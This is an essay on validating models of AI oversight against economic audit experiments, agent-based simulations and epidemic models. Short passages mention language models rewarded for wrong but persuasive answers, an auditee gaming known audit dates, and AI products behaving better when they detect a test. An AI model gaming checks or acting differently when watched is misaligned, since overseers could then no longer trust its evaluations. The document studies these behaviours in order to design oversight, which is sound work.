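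The researchers responded by allowing for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometers apart, which widened the likely range for mid-century from 11–29% to 6–31%. They reported very little correlation beyond that distance. But Schötz had found that regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometers apart were as strongly correlated as near ones, while regions of different countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart had an average correlation of only 0.17. Both findings can be true, because most distant pairs of regions are in different countries and would lower the average correlation for all distant pairs. If so, the correction should be based on whether regions share a country rather than on the distance between them. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the correction had not resolved his objection.

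The researchers retracted the paper on December 3, 2025, agreeing with *Nature* that the changes were too large for a correction, and said they would submit a new version. The figure without Uzbekistan was close to earlier estimates, so the retraction doesn't show that climate damage is small. It does show that Pindyck's complaint has no quick solution, because a damage function estimated from data still depends on choices about its form. A critique from AEI, a conservative US think tank, cites academic work in which 800 plausible versions gave results ranging from large economic gains to large losses.

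### What oversight models have and lack

Oversight modelers can verify their models as thoroughly as climate modelers do, and the Lean proofs go further, but oversight modelers have no law comparable to the conservation of energy. The copying rule in the regulation games uses a formula from physics, but no physical law makes companies copy their competitors. Most payoffs in these games, like the early damage functions, were chosen because they are plausible and easy to calculate with.

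Researchers have tested some components of AI oversight models. The race experiment measured how people respond to risk, and Engels and colleagues measured single steps of supervision. But nobody has yet tested a whole oversight model against the history of a regulator and the AI companies it supervises, because there is little such history so far.

Oversight research also lacks an ensemble of independently developed models. The regulation games by Han and his collaborators share authors, payoffs and copying rules, so they resemble several versions of one climate model.

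A record of accurate forecasts is the hardest support to obtain for an oversight model, partly because it takes time and partly because the forecasts are mainly about human behavior. Hausfather and colleagues could excuse errors about emissions because nobody expects a climate model to predict what people will do. Most errors in an oversight model can't be excused this way. Modelers can still separate some errors about inputs from errors in the model itself by publishing a forecast for every value of the inputs they don't control. For example, they could forecast how many companies will comply at each audit rate. If a government then halves the audit budget, researchers can compare actual compliance with the forecast for the lower rate.

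The check that exposed the Uzbekistan error can already be applied to AI oversight with almost no effort. Engels and colleagues rated 14 language models, so anyone with their data could repeat the analysis 14 times, leaving out a different model each time. If leaving out one model moved the estimated success rate of supervision from 10% to 40%, a developer would know not to rely on either figure.

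## Economic models of audits and enforcement

AI oversight has little history to test a model against, but tax offices and pollution inspectors have checked on people and companies for generations. Economists have modeled this work since the late 1960s, using equations much like those of the audit game. They have also persuaded some governments to run randomized experiments on taxpayers and factories. These experiments confirmed some assumptions of the simple models and overturned others.

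### Tax evasion as a gamble

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people decide whether to break a law by weighing the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this idea to taxes in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). In their model, a taxpayer with income *W* decides how much of it, *E*, to hide. The tax rate is *t*. With probability *p*, the tax office investigates and finds everything, and the taxpayer pays a penalty rate π, higher than *t*, on the hidden income. The taxpayer keeps

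*W* − *t*(*W* − *E*) if there is no investigation

*W* − *t*(*W* − *E*) − π*E* if there is one

Each hidden dollar saves *t* in tax and costs *p*π in expected penalties, so hiding income pays on average when *p* is below *t*/π. With a tax rate of 40% and a penalty rate of 80%, this threshold is 50%.

How much the taxpayer hides depends on how much they dislike risk. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so losing a dollar hurts more than gaining one helps. With an income of 100 and the rates above, the taxpayer does best by hiding 150 × (1 − 2*p*), up to the full 100.

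| Chance of an investigation | Income hidden, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 0 |
| 40% | 30 |
| 30% | 60 |
| 16% or less | 100 |

Tax offices usually investigate far fewer than 16% of taxpayers in a year, so this version of the model implies that nearly everyone hides everything.

The model also predicts, strangely, that people hide less income when the tax rate rises. Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out in 1974 that many countries set the penalty as a multiple of the evaded tax, so a higher tax rate raises the penalty too. A higher rate also leaves people poorer, and therefore more cautious. If the penalty is twice the evaded tax and the chance of an investigation is 40%, raising the tax rate from 40% to 50% cuts the hidden income from 30 to 20.

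### Danish taxpayers

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment carried out with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of over 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups a letter threatening an audit. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that the chance was 50%.

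The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Evasion was modest overall because third parties report most income in Denmark. The earlier audits and the letters made people declare more of their self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

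Many Danes cheated where they could, but they cheated less when an audit became more likely, which supports the assumption that people weigh the risk of getting caught. The experiment contradicted the assumption that a taxpayer faces a single probability of detection, *p*. If an employer has already reported a salary, the authority can catch a false return by comparing two numbers, so *p* is close to 1 for that salary even if audits are rare. For cash from a side job, *p* may be close to zero. Kleven and colleagues found that the standard model could explain their results if it let *p* differ between kinds of income. They also found that higher marginal tax rates slightly increased evasion, contrary to Yitzhaki's prediction.

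The comparison between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence than the letter experiment, because nobody assigned people to kinds of income at random. People who are more willing to cheat may prefer work that no employer reports. But the randomly assigned letters also changed only self-reported income, as the extended model predicts.

A regulator of AI companies could use third-party reports too. For example, if cloud companies reported how much computing power each customer used for training, a developer could not easily understate the size of a training run. A model with one audit probability for every obligation would therefore overestimate cheating about computing power and underestimate cheating about things that only the developer can see, such as internal safety test results.

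### Why a bigger fine may not reduce violations

Allingham and Sandmo treat the chance of an investigation as fixed, but in an inspection game, such as the audit game between a developer and a regulator, the inspector chooses it. A numerical example shows why the audit game's prediction about fines is odd.

Suppose the safety work costs the developer $2 million and the penalty for skipping it is $10 million. An audit costs the regulator $1 million, and skipped work that no audit catches causes $4 million in harm. At equilibrium, the regulator audits 2/10, or 20%, of the time, so that skipping the work costs the developer as much on average as doing it. The developer skips the work 1/4, or 25%, of the time, so that not auditing costs the regulator as much on average as auditing.

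If the government doubles the penalty and the regulator still audits 20% of the time, skipping costs the developer 4 million on average, so it always does the work. Audits then find nothing, so the regulator cuts back to save money. Once it audits less than 10% of the time, skipping pays again. The only stable combination is an audit rate of 10% and the old skipping rate of 25%.

| | Penalty of 10 million | Penalty of 20 million |
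|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 20% | 10% |
| Developer skips the work | 25% | 25% |
| Developer skips the work and no audit catches it | 20% | 22.5% |
| Regulator's average loss | 1 million | 1 million |

The public ends up slightly worse off, because developers skip the work as often as before and the regulator catches fewer of those that do. In 1989 the political scientist George Tsebelis used this result to criticize colleagues who treated the police as a risk that does not react to what criminals do.

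The prediction depends on who receives the fine. If the regulator keeps it, catching a violation saves the regulator 4 million in harm and earns it 10 million. Audits then break even at a skipping rate of 1/14, or about 7%. Doubling the fine lowers that rate to 1/24, or about 4%.

### Laboratory tests of the inspection game

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker tested the prediction in two laboratory experiments. Harsher punishment made inspectors inspect less, as the theory predicts. But it also reduced crime, whereas the theory predicts no change.

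An experiment with a simpler game, matching pennies, suggests why. One player wins if both make the same choice, and the other wins if they differ. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory* (2001), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt raised one player's prize for one of the winning outcomes from 80 cents to $3.20. In theory, that player should still choose each option half the time, because the opponent would anticipate the temptation and adjust. In the experiment, 96% of players chose the option with the bigger prize. People respond to their own payoffs more directly than the theory predicts, so someone facing a bigger fine is likely to behave better even if the inspector will soon inspect less.

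Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues compared fines with bonuses for compliance in *Encouraging Compliance* (2014). In their version, the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses, so the theory predicts that fines deter violations and that bonuses encourage them by making it more expensive to inspect honest people. Fines did deter violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

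A government would therefore be wrong to dismiss larger fines because of the algebra alone. The prediction may also fail outside the laboratory, because inspectors in these experiments pay for each inspection themselves and can stop at any time, whereas a legislature often sets an agency's budget years ahead. If audits continue at the same rate, a larger fine deters violations in the ordinary way. To know which prediction applies, a modeler would need to find out how quickly the agency cuts its audits when it stops finding violations.

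### An inspection game for training AI systems

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use an inspection game to train language models. One model, the solver, answers a problem, and another, the auditor, decides whether to check the answer. The solver gets some extra benefit from bad answers, because ordinary training can reward an answer that is wrong but persuasive. The auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches, pays for every audit, and pays extra if it audits a good answer. At equilibrium,

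share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

audit rate = solver's benefit from a bad answer / (solver's reward for a good answer − its reward when caught)

The solver's punishment appears only in the second formula, so a harsher punishment reduces audits and leaves the share of good answers unchanged, as in the game between developer and regulator. Suppose the auditor earns 4 points for a catch, and loses 1 point for each audit and 1 more for each false alarm. Then 60% of answers are good, whatever the punishment. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 9 points increases this to 80%.

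Agarwal and colleagues also note that training may not settle at this equilibrium, so they added a program that repeatedly switches both models' rewards among eight sets based on recent results. They tested it on a small coding model from the Qwen2.5 family. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a test meant to expose a bug or declined to object. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems for which the solver wrote an incorrect program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while with fixed rewards it stayed near 60%.

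This is a large improvement, but each version had only one training run, and part of the improvement came from the solver declining more often. On a second set of problems, the solver gave fewer wrong programs than one trained with simple fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems.

The experiment did not test the prediction about punishment, because the researchers did not change the solver's punishment alone and record the rates of audits and wrong answers. They could do this with few resources by training the same two models several times, with a different punishment each time, and measuring both rates. This would be direct evidence because the theory here is about how AI models respond to training, unlike a game in which language models stand in for regulators.

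### Factories in Gujarat

In the simple audit game, an auditor who looks for a violation always finds and reports it. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. Taking and analyzing the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

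The researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules for two years.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the colleges'.

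Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of readings just below the limit, compared with 19% for the colleges.

Across all pollutants, false reports of compliance made up about 29% of the readings under the old rules, and the new rules cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the difference came from the incentives and not from a better choice of auditors.

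Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

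The experiment supports the assumption that companies respond to expected penalties, since the plants with the most to lose cleaned up the most. It contradicts the assumption that audits are reliable. Under the old rules, about 44% of the colleges' readings were above the limit, but auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of all readings, hiding about two-thirds of the violations. Under the new rules, they hid about one in seven. In the numerical example above, where the safety work costs 2 million and the penalty is 10 million, the regulator needs to audit 20% of the time if auditors report every violation, 23% if they hide one in seven, and 60% if they hide two-thirds.

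Duflo and colleagues could not determine which of the four changes mattered most, because the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison was not randomized. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. A high fixed fee, for instance, does not stop a factory from shopping for a lenient auditor.

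### A similar trial with AI auditors

There are too few leading AI developers to divide into two groups, so a similar trial would have to begin with products that many companies sell, such as software for screening job applicants. Half of the companies would choose and pay their own auditors. The others would get randomly assigned auditors, paid from a fund to which all the companies contribute, and a second team would repeat some of the tests without warning.

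Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. This was not practical in Gujarat, because it would be hard to change a factory's pollution secretly. But with a company's permission, the organizers could also give an auditor a copy of the company's software with a known flaw, such as a bias against applicants from one town, and count how often the auditor finds and reports it.

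The trial would not have to be very large. If ordinary auditors approved 29% of the flawed products and independent ones only 6%, about 40 flawed products in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If independent auditors still approved 15%, the trial would need about 130 in each group. The organizers would also need to test the companies' later products to see whether more honest reports led companies to fix the problems, since the reports would do little good otherwise.

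In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters for the day. An AI product might also behave better when it detects a test, so the second team's tests would have to look like ordinary use. To learn which rule matters, the organizers could also add groups in which only the payment method or only the repeat testing changes.

### Do unrealistic assumptions matter?

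Milton Friedman gave the classic defense of models with false assumptions in his essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists should judge a theory by how accurately it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions describe reality. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the path of the ball, so a theory that assumes he knows them will predict his shots well. Similarly, companies behave as if they maximize profits, because those that don't tend to go out of business. On this view, it doesn't matter that no AI company calculates *c*/*F* before deciding whether to do its safety work.

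Friedman was right that every useful model leaves things out, and his emphasis on a theory's purpose resembles Parker's view that a model only has to be adequate for a purpose. Paul Samuelson objected in 1963 that a theory's assumptions are also claims about the world, so a theory with a false assumption has already made a false prediction. Friedman could reply that he cares only about the predictions the theory is meant to make.

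Daniel Hausman's 1992 objection is harder to answer. Someone buying a used car wants to know how it will run next year. A short test drive can't show that, so it makes sense to look under the hood. Policymakers are in a similar position because they want to know what will happen under conditions nobody has tried.

In Gujarat, a model that assumed honest auditors and effective penalties would have predicted that nearly all audits would report compliance. For soot and dust, 93% did, but the auditors were making up readings. A regulator who trusted the model on this evidence would have seen no need for reform. The colleges' visits revealed the problem because they tested whether the auditors were honest.

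Alan Musgrave argued in 1981 that economists use "unrealistic assumption" for several different things. A physicist who ignores air resistance may mean that it has no noticeable effect, or that the theory applies only where there is hardly any air. The assumption that audits never miss is ambiguous in the same way. The modeler may mean that misses are too rare to matter, which the evidence from Gujarat shows was false there. Or the modeler may mean that the theory applies only to reliable audits, in which case it may still be useful, but not for a system like Gujarat's old one. If modelers said which they meant, policymakers would know what to check.

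Friedman's standard is especially hard to apply to AI oversight. Few predictions about regulated AI companies can be tested yet, and some concern disasters that everyone hopes to avoid. Competition has also had little time to eliminate companies that weigh their risks badly. For some decisions, evidence about a model's assumptions may be the only evidence available in time.

### When the audited company adapts

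Robert Lucas described a related problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But workers and companies came to expect the inflation and accounted for it when setting wages and prices. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high. The pattern had depended on what people expected under the old policy, and it broke down when the policy changed. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

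The same thing could happen with audits of AI developers. Suppose developers submit monthly safety reports, and a regulator audits some of them on random, secret dates. If 10% of the audited reports are false, the regulator can reasonably conclude that about 10% of all reports are false, because the dates are random. The regulator then starts publishing the dates in advance so that companies can prepare their records. Developers make sure their reports for those months are accurate and take less care with the others. The audits now find no false reports, while the true share stays at 10% or rises. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, a simulated company that knows the dates does this, and its auditors measure no misreporting.

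More data from the years of secret audits would not help, since those data describe developers who did not know the dates. Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when a policy changes, such as what people want and what their choices cost, and to work out from that how people would behave under the new policy. The inspection game follows this approach by deriving both sides' behavior from their payoffs. It can therefore predict what both sides will do when a fine changes, whereas a study of past fines might assume that audits continue as before.

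But a policy can also change what people want. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied Israeli day-care centers that began to fine parents for picking up their children late. More parents then came late, and lateness stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. The parents had apparently felt guilty about being late and now felt that they were paying for a service. A model that treated the fine only as an extra cost would have predicted fewer late parents. An AI company might similarly come to regard a fine for skipped safety tests as a fee. To answer the Lucas critique, modelers therefore have to write down payoffs and also test whether a model fitted under one policy can predict behavior under another.

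### Predicting how families would respond to a new policy

Wolpin and Todd (2006) carried out such a test in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. Mexico's PROGRESA program paid poor families whose children attended school regularly, and the payments were worth about a quarter of the average family's income. The government randomly assigned 320 rural villages to the program and 186 to a control group, which received nothing during the study.

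The economists modeled how parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each of their children will go to school, work for pay or stay at home. They fitted the model only to families in the control villages and to families in the program villages before the payments began. They then predicted how many children in the program villages would attend school once their parents could earn the subsidy.

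Nobody in the data used for fitting had received a subsidy, so the economists used children's wages to make the prediction. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned. This amount varied from place to place, and the variation can reveal the effect of a subsidy. In a simplified example, a family has an income of 500 pesos, its child could earn 100, and the subsidy is 30.

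| | Child attends school | Child works |
|---|---|---|
| Income 500, wage 100, subsidy 30 | 530 | 600 |
| Income 530, wage 70, no subsidy | 530 | 600 |

The two families face the same choice. If they have the same preferences, researchers can predict how the first will behave with a subsidy by observing how the second behaves without one.

*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003), an earlier version of the study, compares actual and predicted attendance rates for children aged 12 to 15 in the program villages. The rates differed by less than one percentage point, at 74.4% and 74.9% for girls and 76.3% and 77.1% for boys. This close match is less impressive than it sounds because most of these children would have attended school anyway. Predicting how much the program raised attendance was harder. For girls, the increase measured in the trial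 was between 7.9 and 10.3 percentage points, depending on the method of comparison. The model predicted an increase of 10.1 points for girls in the program villages, based on their situation before the payments, and slightly less than 7.9 points for girls in the control villages.

The model was less accurate for boys. It predicted about the same increase as for girls, but the measured increase was smaller and mostly not statistically significant. It also overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school. The test therefore supports using the model to predict the program's effect on girls, but gives much less reason to trust it for boys.

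This was a demanding out-of-sample test because the families left out of the fitting faced a policy that none of the other families had faced. If the economists had instead set aside some of the control families at random, a model that merely described attendance without a subsidy could have passed. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) explains that random assignment also helped, because it makes the groups alike, so a failed forecast is due to the model and not to some hidden difference between the families. By contrast, the new model of the AI race experiment had no such test, because the researchers fitted it to all three groups of players.

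Holding back data also limits the common bad habit of adjusting a model until it fits. The economist David Wise had used the same approach in 1985 with a housing subsidy, but few others did so over the next two decades. Its weakness is that it relies on the modelers' discipline in ignoring the held-back data. The data from the program villages already existed when Todd and Wolpin built their model, and Todd had co-written an earlier study of the program's effects. The organizers of a new trial could avoid this problem by sealing the results until the modelers had submitted their predictions.

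The test mattered because the economists wanted to compare policies that Mexico had not tried. In one simulation, the government stopped paying for the lower grades, which nearly all children completed anyway, and spent the same money on larger payments from sixth grade on. The predicted gain in schooling was about 25% larger than under the original payments. The trial could not have shown this, because every eligible family was offered the same payment schedule. Galiani, an economist at the University of Maryland, recommends fitting a model to some of the variation that an experiment creates and saving the rest to test it.

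Researchers could try the same approach in a trial of AI audits. In the audit game, a developer compares the cost of its safety work with the expected penalty, so lowering the cost by a million dollars should affect compliance as much as raising the expected penalty by a million. Because safety work costs some companies much more than others, researchers could measure how compliance varies with that cost under the old rules. They could then use the result to predict compliance among companies that a regulator had randomly chosen for higher penalties. If those companies complied less than predicted, the researchers would have found a problem like the one at the day-care centers before a government used the model to set fines for a whole industry.

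## Agent-based models of societies and epidemics

An agent-based model has many agents, each following its own rules, so researchers usually have to run the program to find out what happens, whereas the audit game has only two players and can be solved with a few lines of algebra. Agent-based models can include things that equations handle badly, such as families of different ages or a valley with good and bad soil. But a result may come from a detail that the modeler chose without much thought, and quite different rules may produce the same collective pattern. Researchers have found both problems when re-examining well-known models.

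### Punishing people who fail to punish

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, simulated a group with nobody in charge, whose members have to police one another. Each of 20 players gets four chances per generation to cheat, for example on an exam. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each of the others sees the cheating with probability *S*, which varies at random from one chance to the next. The player knows *S* before deciding whether to cheat. Anyone who sees the cheating can punish it, which takes 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher.

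Players differ in boldness and vengefulness. A player cheats when the chance of being seen is lower than their boldness, and vengefulness is the probability that they punish cheating they have seen. In Axelrod's example, a player called Lee has a boldness of 2/7 and a vengefulness of 4/7. Lee gains 3 points by cheating once, but loses 9 when one player sees it and punishes Lee. Lee also loses 1 point for each of the 36 times the others cheat, and 2 points for each of the nine times Lee punishes them. Lee's total is −60.

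After each generation, players who scored well above average leave two copies of themselves, those who scored well below average leave none, and the rest leave one. A few traits then change at random. Axelrod prefers to interpret this as people imitating those who are doing better, as in the regulation games.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each, and got three different outcomes. In two runs players cheated freely and almost nobody punished them, in two there was little cheating and little punishment, and in one a moderate amount of punishment kept cheating rare. From how the traits changed between generations, Axelrod concluded that the norm against cheating would eventually collapse, because punishing harms the punisher and brings them no benefit.

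Axelrod then added a "metanorm", which allowed players to also punish anyone who had seen cheating and let it pass, with the same payoffs as before. This time players stopped cheating in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating "if the initial conditions are favorable enough".

### The same model after a million generations

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, wrote their own program from Axelrod's description and ran it 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. Without the metanorm, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. With the metanorm, the norm was in place in nearly every run after 100 generations but usually collapsed later.

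Axelrod's five runs were therefore misleading mainly because they were short. A thousand runs of 100 generations would have given the same wrong impression. Favorable initial conditions matter only for a while. Random changes can turn any population into any other, so the long-run share of time the model spends in each state does not depend on where it started.

A short calculation helps to explain the collapse. Suppose that everyone always punishes. A player who cheats when the chance of being seen is *S* gains 3 points and loses an average of 171*S*, because each of 19 others may take away 9 points. Each of the others loses 1 point from the cheating and an average of 2*S* from punishing it. The cheat does better than the others only if

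3 − 171*S* > −1 − 2*S*, or *S* < 4/169

which is about 2.4%. Cheating therefore almost disappears, and what remains is very hard to see.

In Axelrod's model, however, a failure to punish has the same chance *S* of being seen as the cheating did. If the others always punish what they see, a player who sees cheating and lets it pass can expect to lose 162*S* points, because each of 18 others may notice and take away 9. Punishing loses the player 2 points, so letting it pass is better for the player when *S* is below about 1.2%. If the others punish only half the time, this threshold rises to about 2.5%, so every fall in vengefulness makes a further fall more likely. During periods when nobody cheats, everyone has the same score and vengefulness drifts at random, so it may be too low to deter anyone when cheating starts again.

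Galan and Izquierdo also changed details that Axelrod had no strong reason to fix as he did.

| Change to the metanorms model | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| None | Held at first, usually collapsed in the long run |
| Random changes in traits a tenth as common | Collapsed much sooner |
| Punishment for not punishing, and its cost, a tenth as large | Collapsed quickly and stayed that way |
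| Program repeatedly picks two players and copies the better one | Collapsed quickly in almost all runs |
| Reward for cheating raised from 3 to 10 | Held in almost all runs |

The last result follows from the calculation above, though it seems backward. A reward of 10 raises the limit for profitable cheating from 4/169 to 11/169, or 6.5%. More of the cheating is then visible, so players who fail to punish it get caught, and the rest keep punishing. Galan and Izquierdo also consider the original payoffs unrealistic. In one round, a player can gain at most 3 points by cheating but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish.

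Rebuilding a program from its description also exposes gaps, because the second programmer has to fill them. Axelrod's paper does not specify what happens when all players have the same score. Galan and Izquierdo chose a rule for this case and warned that a different one could change the long-term results significantly. Such ties are common when nobody is cheating, so the missing detail affects how long the norm lasts.

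One could object that no society keeps the same rules for a million generations. If a generation represents a month, Axelrod's 100 generations are about eight years, which may be as far ahead as a regulator plans. Galan and Izquierdo reply that nothing in the model fixes the length of a generation, and that a simulation isn't needed to show that metanorms can delay a collapse. Some of their other changes also answer the objection, because they make the norm collapse quickly. They don't blame Axelrod, who lacked the computing power for such tests in 1986 and later called for more replication.

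This comparison identifies an assumption that matters for the design of oversight, but it isn't validation, because it includes no real group. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges repeated a fixed share of the auditors' readings, whether or not a factory's pollution was easy to spot. In Axelrod's model, checks at a fixed rate like this, with a large enough fine, would keep punishment worthwhile even when cheating was hard to see.

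### A valley with and without its people

Archaeologists can compare a simulated society with a real one. Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, in *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (2002), simulated Long House Valley in Arizona, where ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples grew maize until about 1300. Researchers had used tree rings, sediments and pollen to reconstruct how much maize each hectare could have produced each year, and excavations and surveys to estimate how many households lived in the valley.

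In the Artificial Anasazi model, each agent is a household of five people that needs 800 kilograms of maize a year. When its stored grain and expected harvest are not enough, the household moves to the nearest free plot that can feed it, or leaves the valley if there is none. Households die out at a certain age, and new ones form when daughters grow up.

An earlier version of the model had produced far too many people. Axtell and colleagues then let households differ in how long they lived and how long they had children, and adjusted eight parameters until the simulated population matched the archaeological record as closely as possible. The new population curve was somewhat low for the first 200 years and somewhat high at its peak just after 1100, but otherwise followed the record closely. Axtell and colleagues wrote that their account "goes a long way toward explaining this history", and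 that differences between households were crucial to the close match.

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and found that its success depended on two of its parameters, which adjust the valley's carrying capacity (the number of households the land could feed). This capacity can be calculated without agents by counting the plots that produce enough maize for a household each year. The agents' behavior improved the match only modestly over this count.

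The tables in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* show that the full model and the simple count both fit best when all harvests are cut to about 55% of the reconstructed values and the variation between harvests is four times the original setting. After this cut, a typical plot in the best part of the valley produces about 670 kilograms even in the wettest years, too little for one household. The population then depends on how many plots are much better than typical, which depends largely on the variation. So the two adjusted parameters set the general level of the population, and the climate data supply most of its rises and falls.

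Janssen's result is compatible with the idea that climate drove the valley's history, but it counts against the claim that differences between households were crucial. Axtell and colleagues introduced those differences at the same time as they began adjusting the harvests, and the harvest adjustments seem to account for most of the improvement.

A model that matches a population curve may reveal little about behavior. Suppose a valley can feed 200 households until a drought reduces this to 80. In one model, families move to the nearest adequate plot, and in another, they move to the most fertile one. If the population grows fast enough to fill the valley, both models give about 200 households before the drought and 80 after it. The archaeological count would match both equally well, so the likelihood ratio between the two rules is 1. *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind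 the socio-agricultural behavior* reports that critics have called Artificial Anasazi only one candidate explanation of the population curve.

A model of AI oversight could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher feeds the actual growth in AI use into a simulation of developers and regulators, and the simulated number of accidents follows the real number. If accidents rise with use, almost any rule for the developers would have given this result. The researcher can check this as Janssen did, by replacing the developers' decisions with a constant number of accidents per user and seeing how much worse the match becomes.

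The model's mismatch with part of the record may be more informative. In the simulation, some households stay in the north of the valley after 1300, where the land could still feed them, but the real families all left. Axtell and colleagues inferred that social reasons, and perhaps disease, must have played a part. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the estimate of how many people the land could feed, which they had adjusted to fit the earlier population.

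### CovidSim and the quality of its code

On March 16, 2020, a group at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which suggested that COVID-19 could kill up to half a million people in the UK if nobody acted to slow it. According to the University of Cambridge, people have cited the model behind the report, CovidSim, as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed. CovidSim simulates individuals who infect one another at home, school, university and work, and researchers can use it to estimate the effect of closing schools or isolating patients.

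Imperial did not publish the code immediately. According to Communications of the ACM, the program had about 15,000 lines, which Ferguson's group had adapted from decades of earlier models. Programmers harshly criticized the cleaned-up version that appeared in April. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reports that software engineers called the code "a buggy mess", but also that the results were reproducible. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, ran the released program and obtained numbers mostly within 5% of those in Report 9.

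This dispute was entirely about verification. Eglen's rerun showed that the published numbers came from the model, but it could not rule out bugs, because a bug gives the same wrong answer every time. Eglen used the cleaned-up code, so the rerun is also some evidence that the cleaning had not removed an error large enough to change the conclusions. Galan and Izquierdo's test was stricter because they wrote a new program without using the original code. Messy code doesn't make a forecast wrong, but the critics had a point, because it makes errors harder to find.

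Eglen did not review the epidemiology. A perfectly written program would still have needed evidence about how quickly the virus spread and whether people would stay at home.

### 940 inputs and three that dominated

In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) studied the model's inputs without changing the model itself. They counted 940 parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, were not used for COVID-19 at the time. With advice from the Imperial team, they chose 60 to vary in exploratory tests and kept 19 for the final analysis. They gave each a plausible range, based on data or expert opinion, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

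In both scenarios, patients isolate and their households quarantine. The government also closes schools and universities and orders social distancing whenever weekly admissions to intensive care exceed one threshold. It lifts these measures when admissions fall below another. The table gives uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the average.

| | Strict scenario | Loose scenario |
|---|---|---|
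| People infected by each case at the start | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly admissions that start and end the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Average uncertainty in the inputs | 20% | 20% |
| Average uncertainty in predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Share of the variation due to three inputs | About 50% | About 67% |

The model therefore magnified the uncertainty in its inputs two to three times. Some magnification is natural in an epidemic. If each case infects 2.6 others, one case leads to about 14,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. If the true infection number is 10% lower, the tenth round has about 5,000 cases, and if it is 10% higher, about 37,000.

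Report 9 gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths for the strict scenario. The average across Edeling and colleagues' runs was almost twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many. Edeling and colleagues argue that policymakers should see the whole range. In the loose scenario, for example, Report 9's forecast reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but the same model could reach that number in under 200 days with other plausible inputs.

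The three dominant inputs were how far social distancing reduces contact, how long patients wait before isolating, and how long an infected person takes to become infectious. The last mattered only briefly, near the start. Much of the uncertainty therefore came from how people and institutions would respond to the epidemic, and measuring just a few inputs better would substantially reduce the uncertainty.

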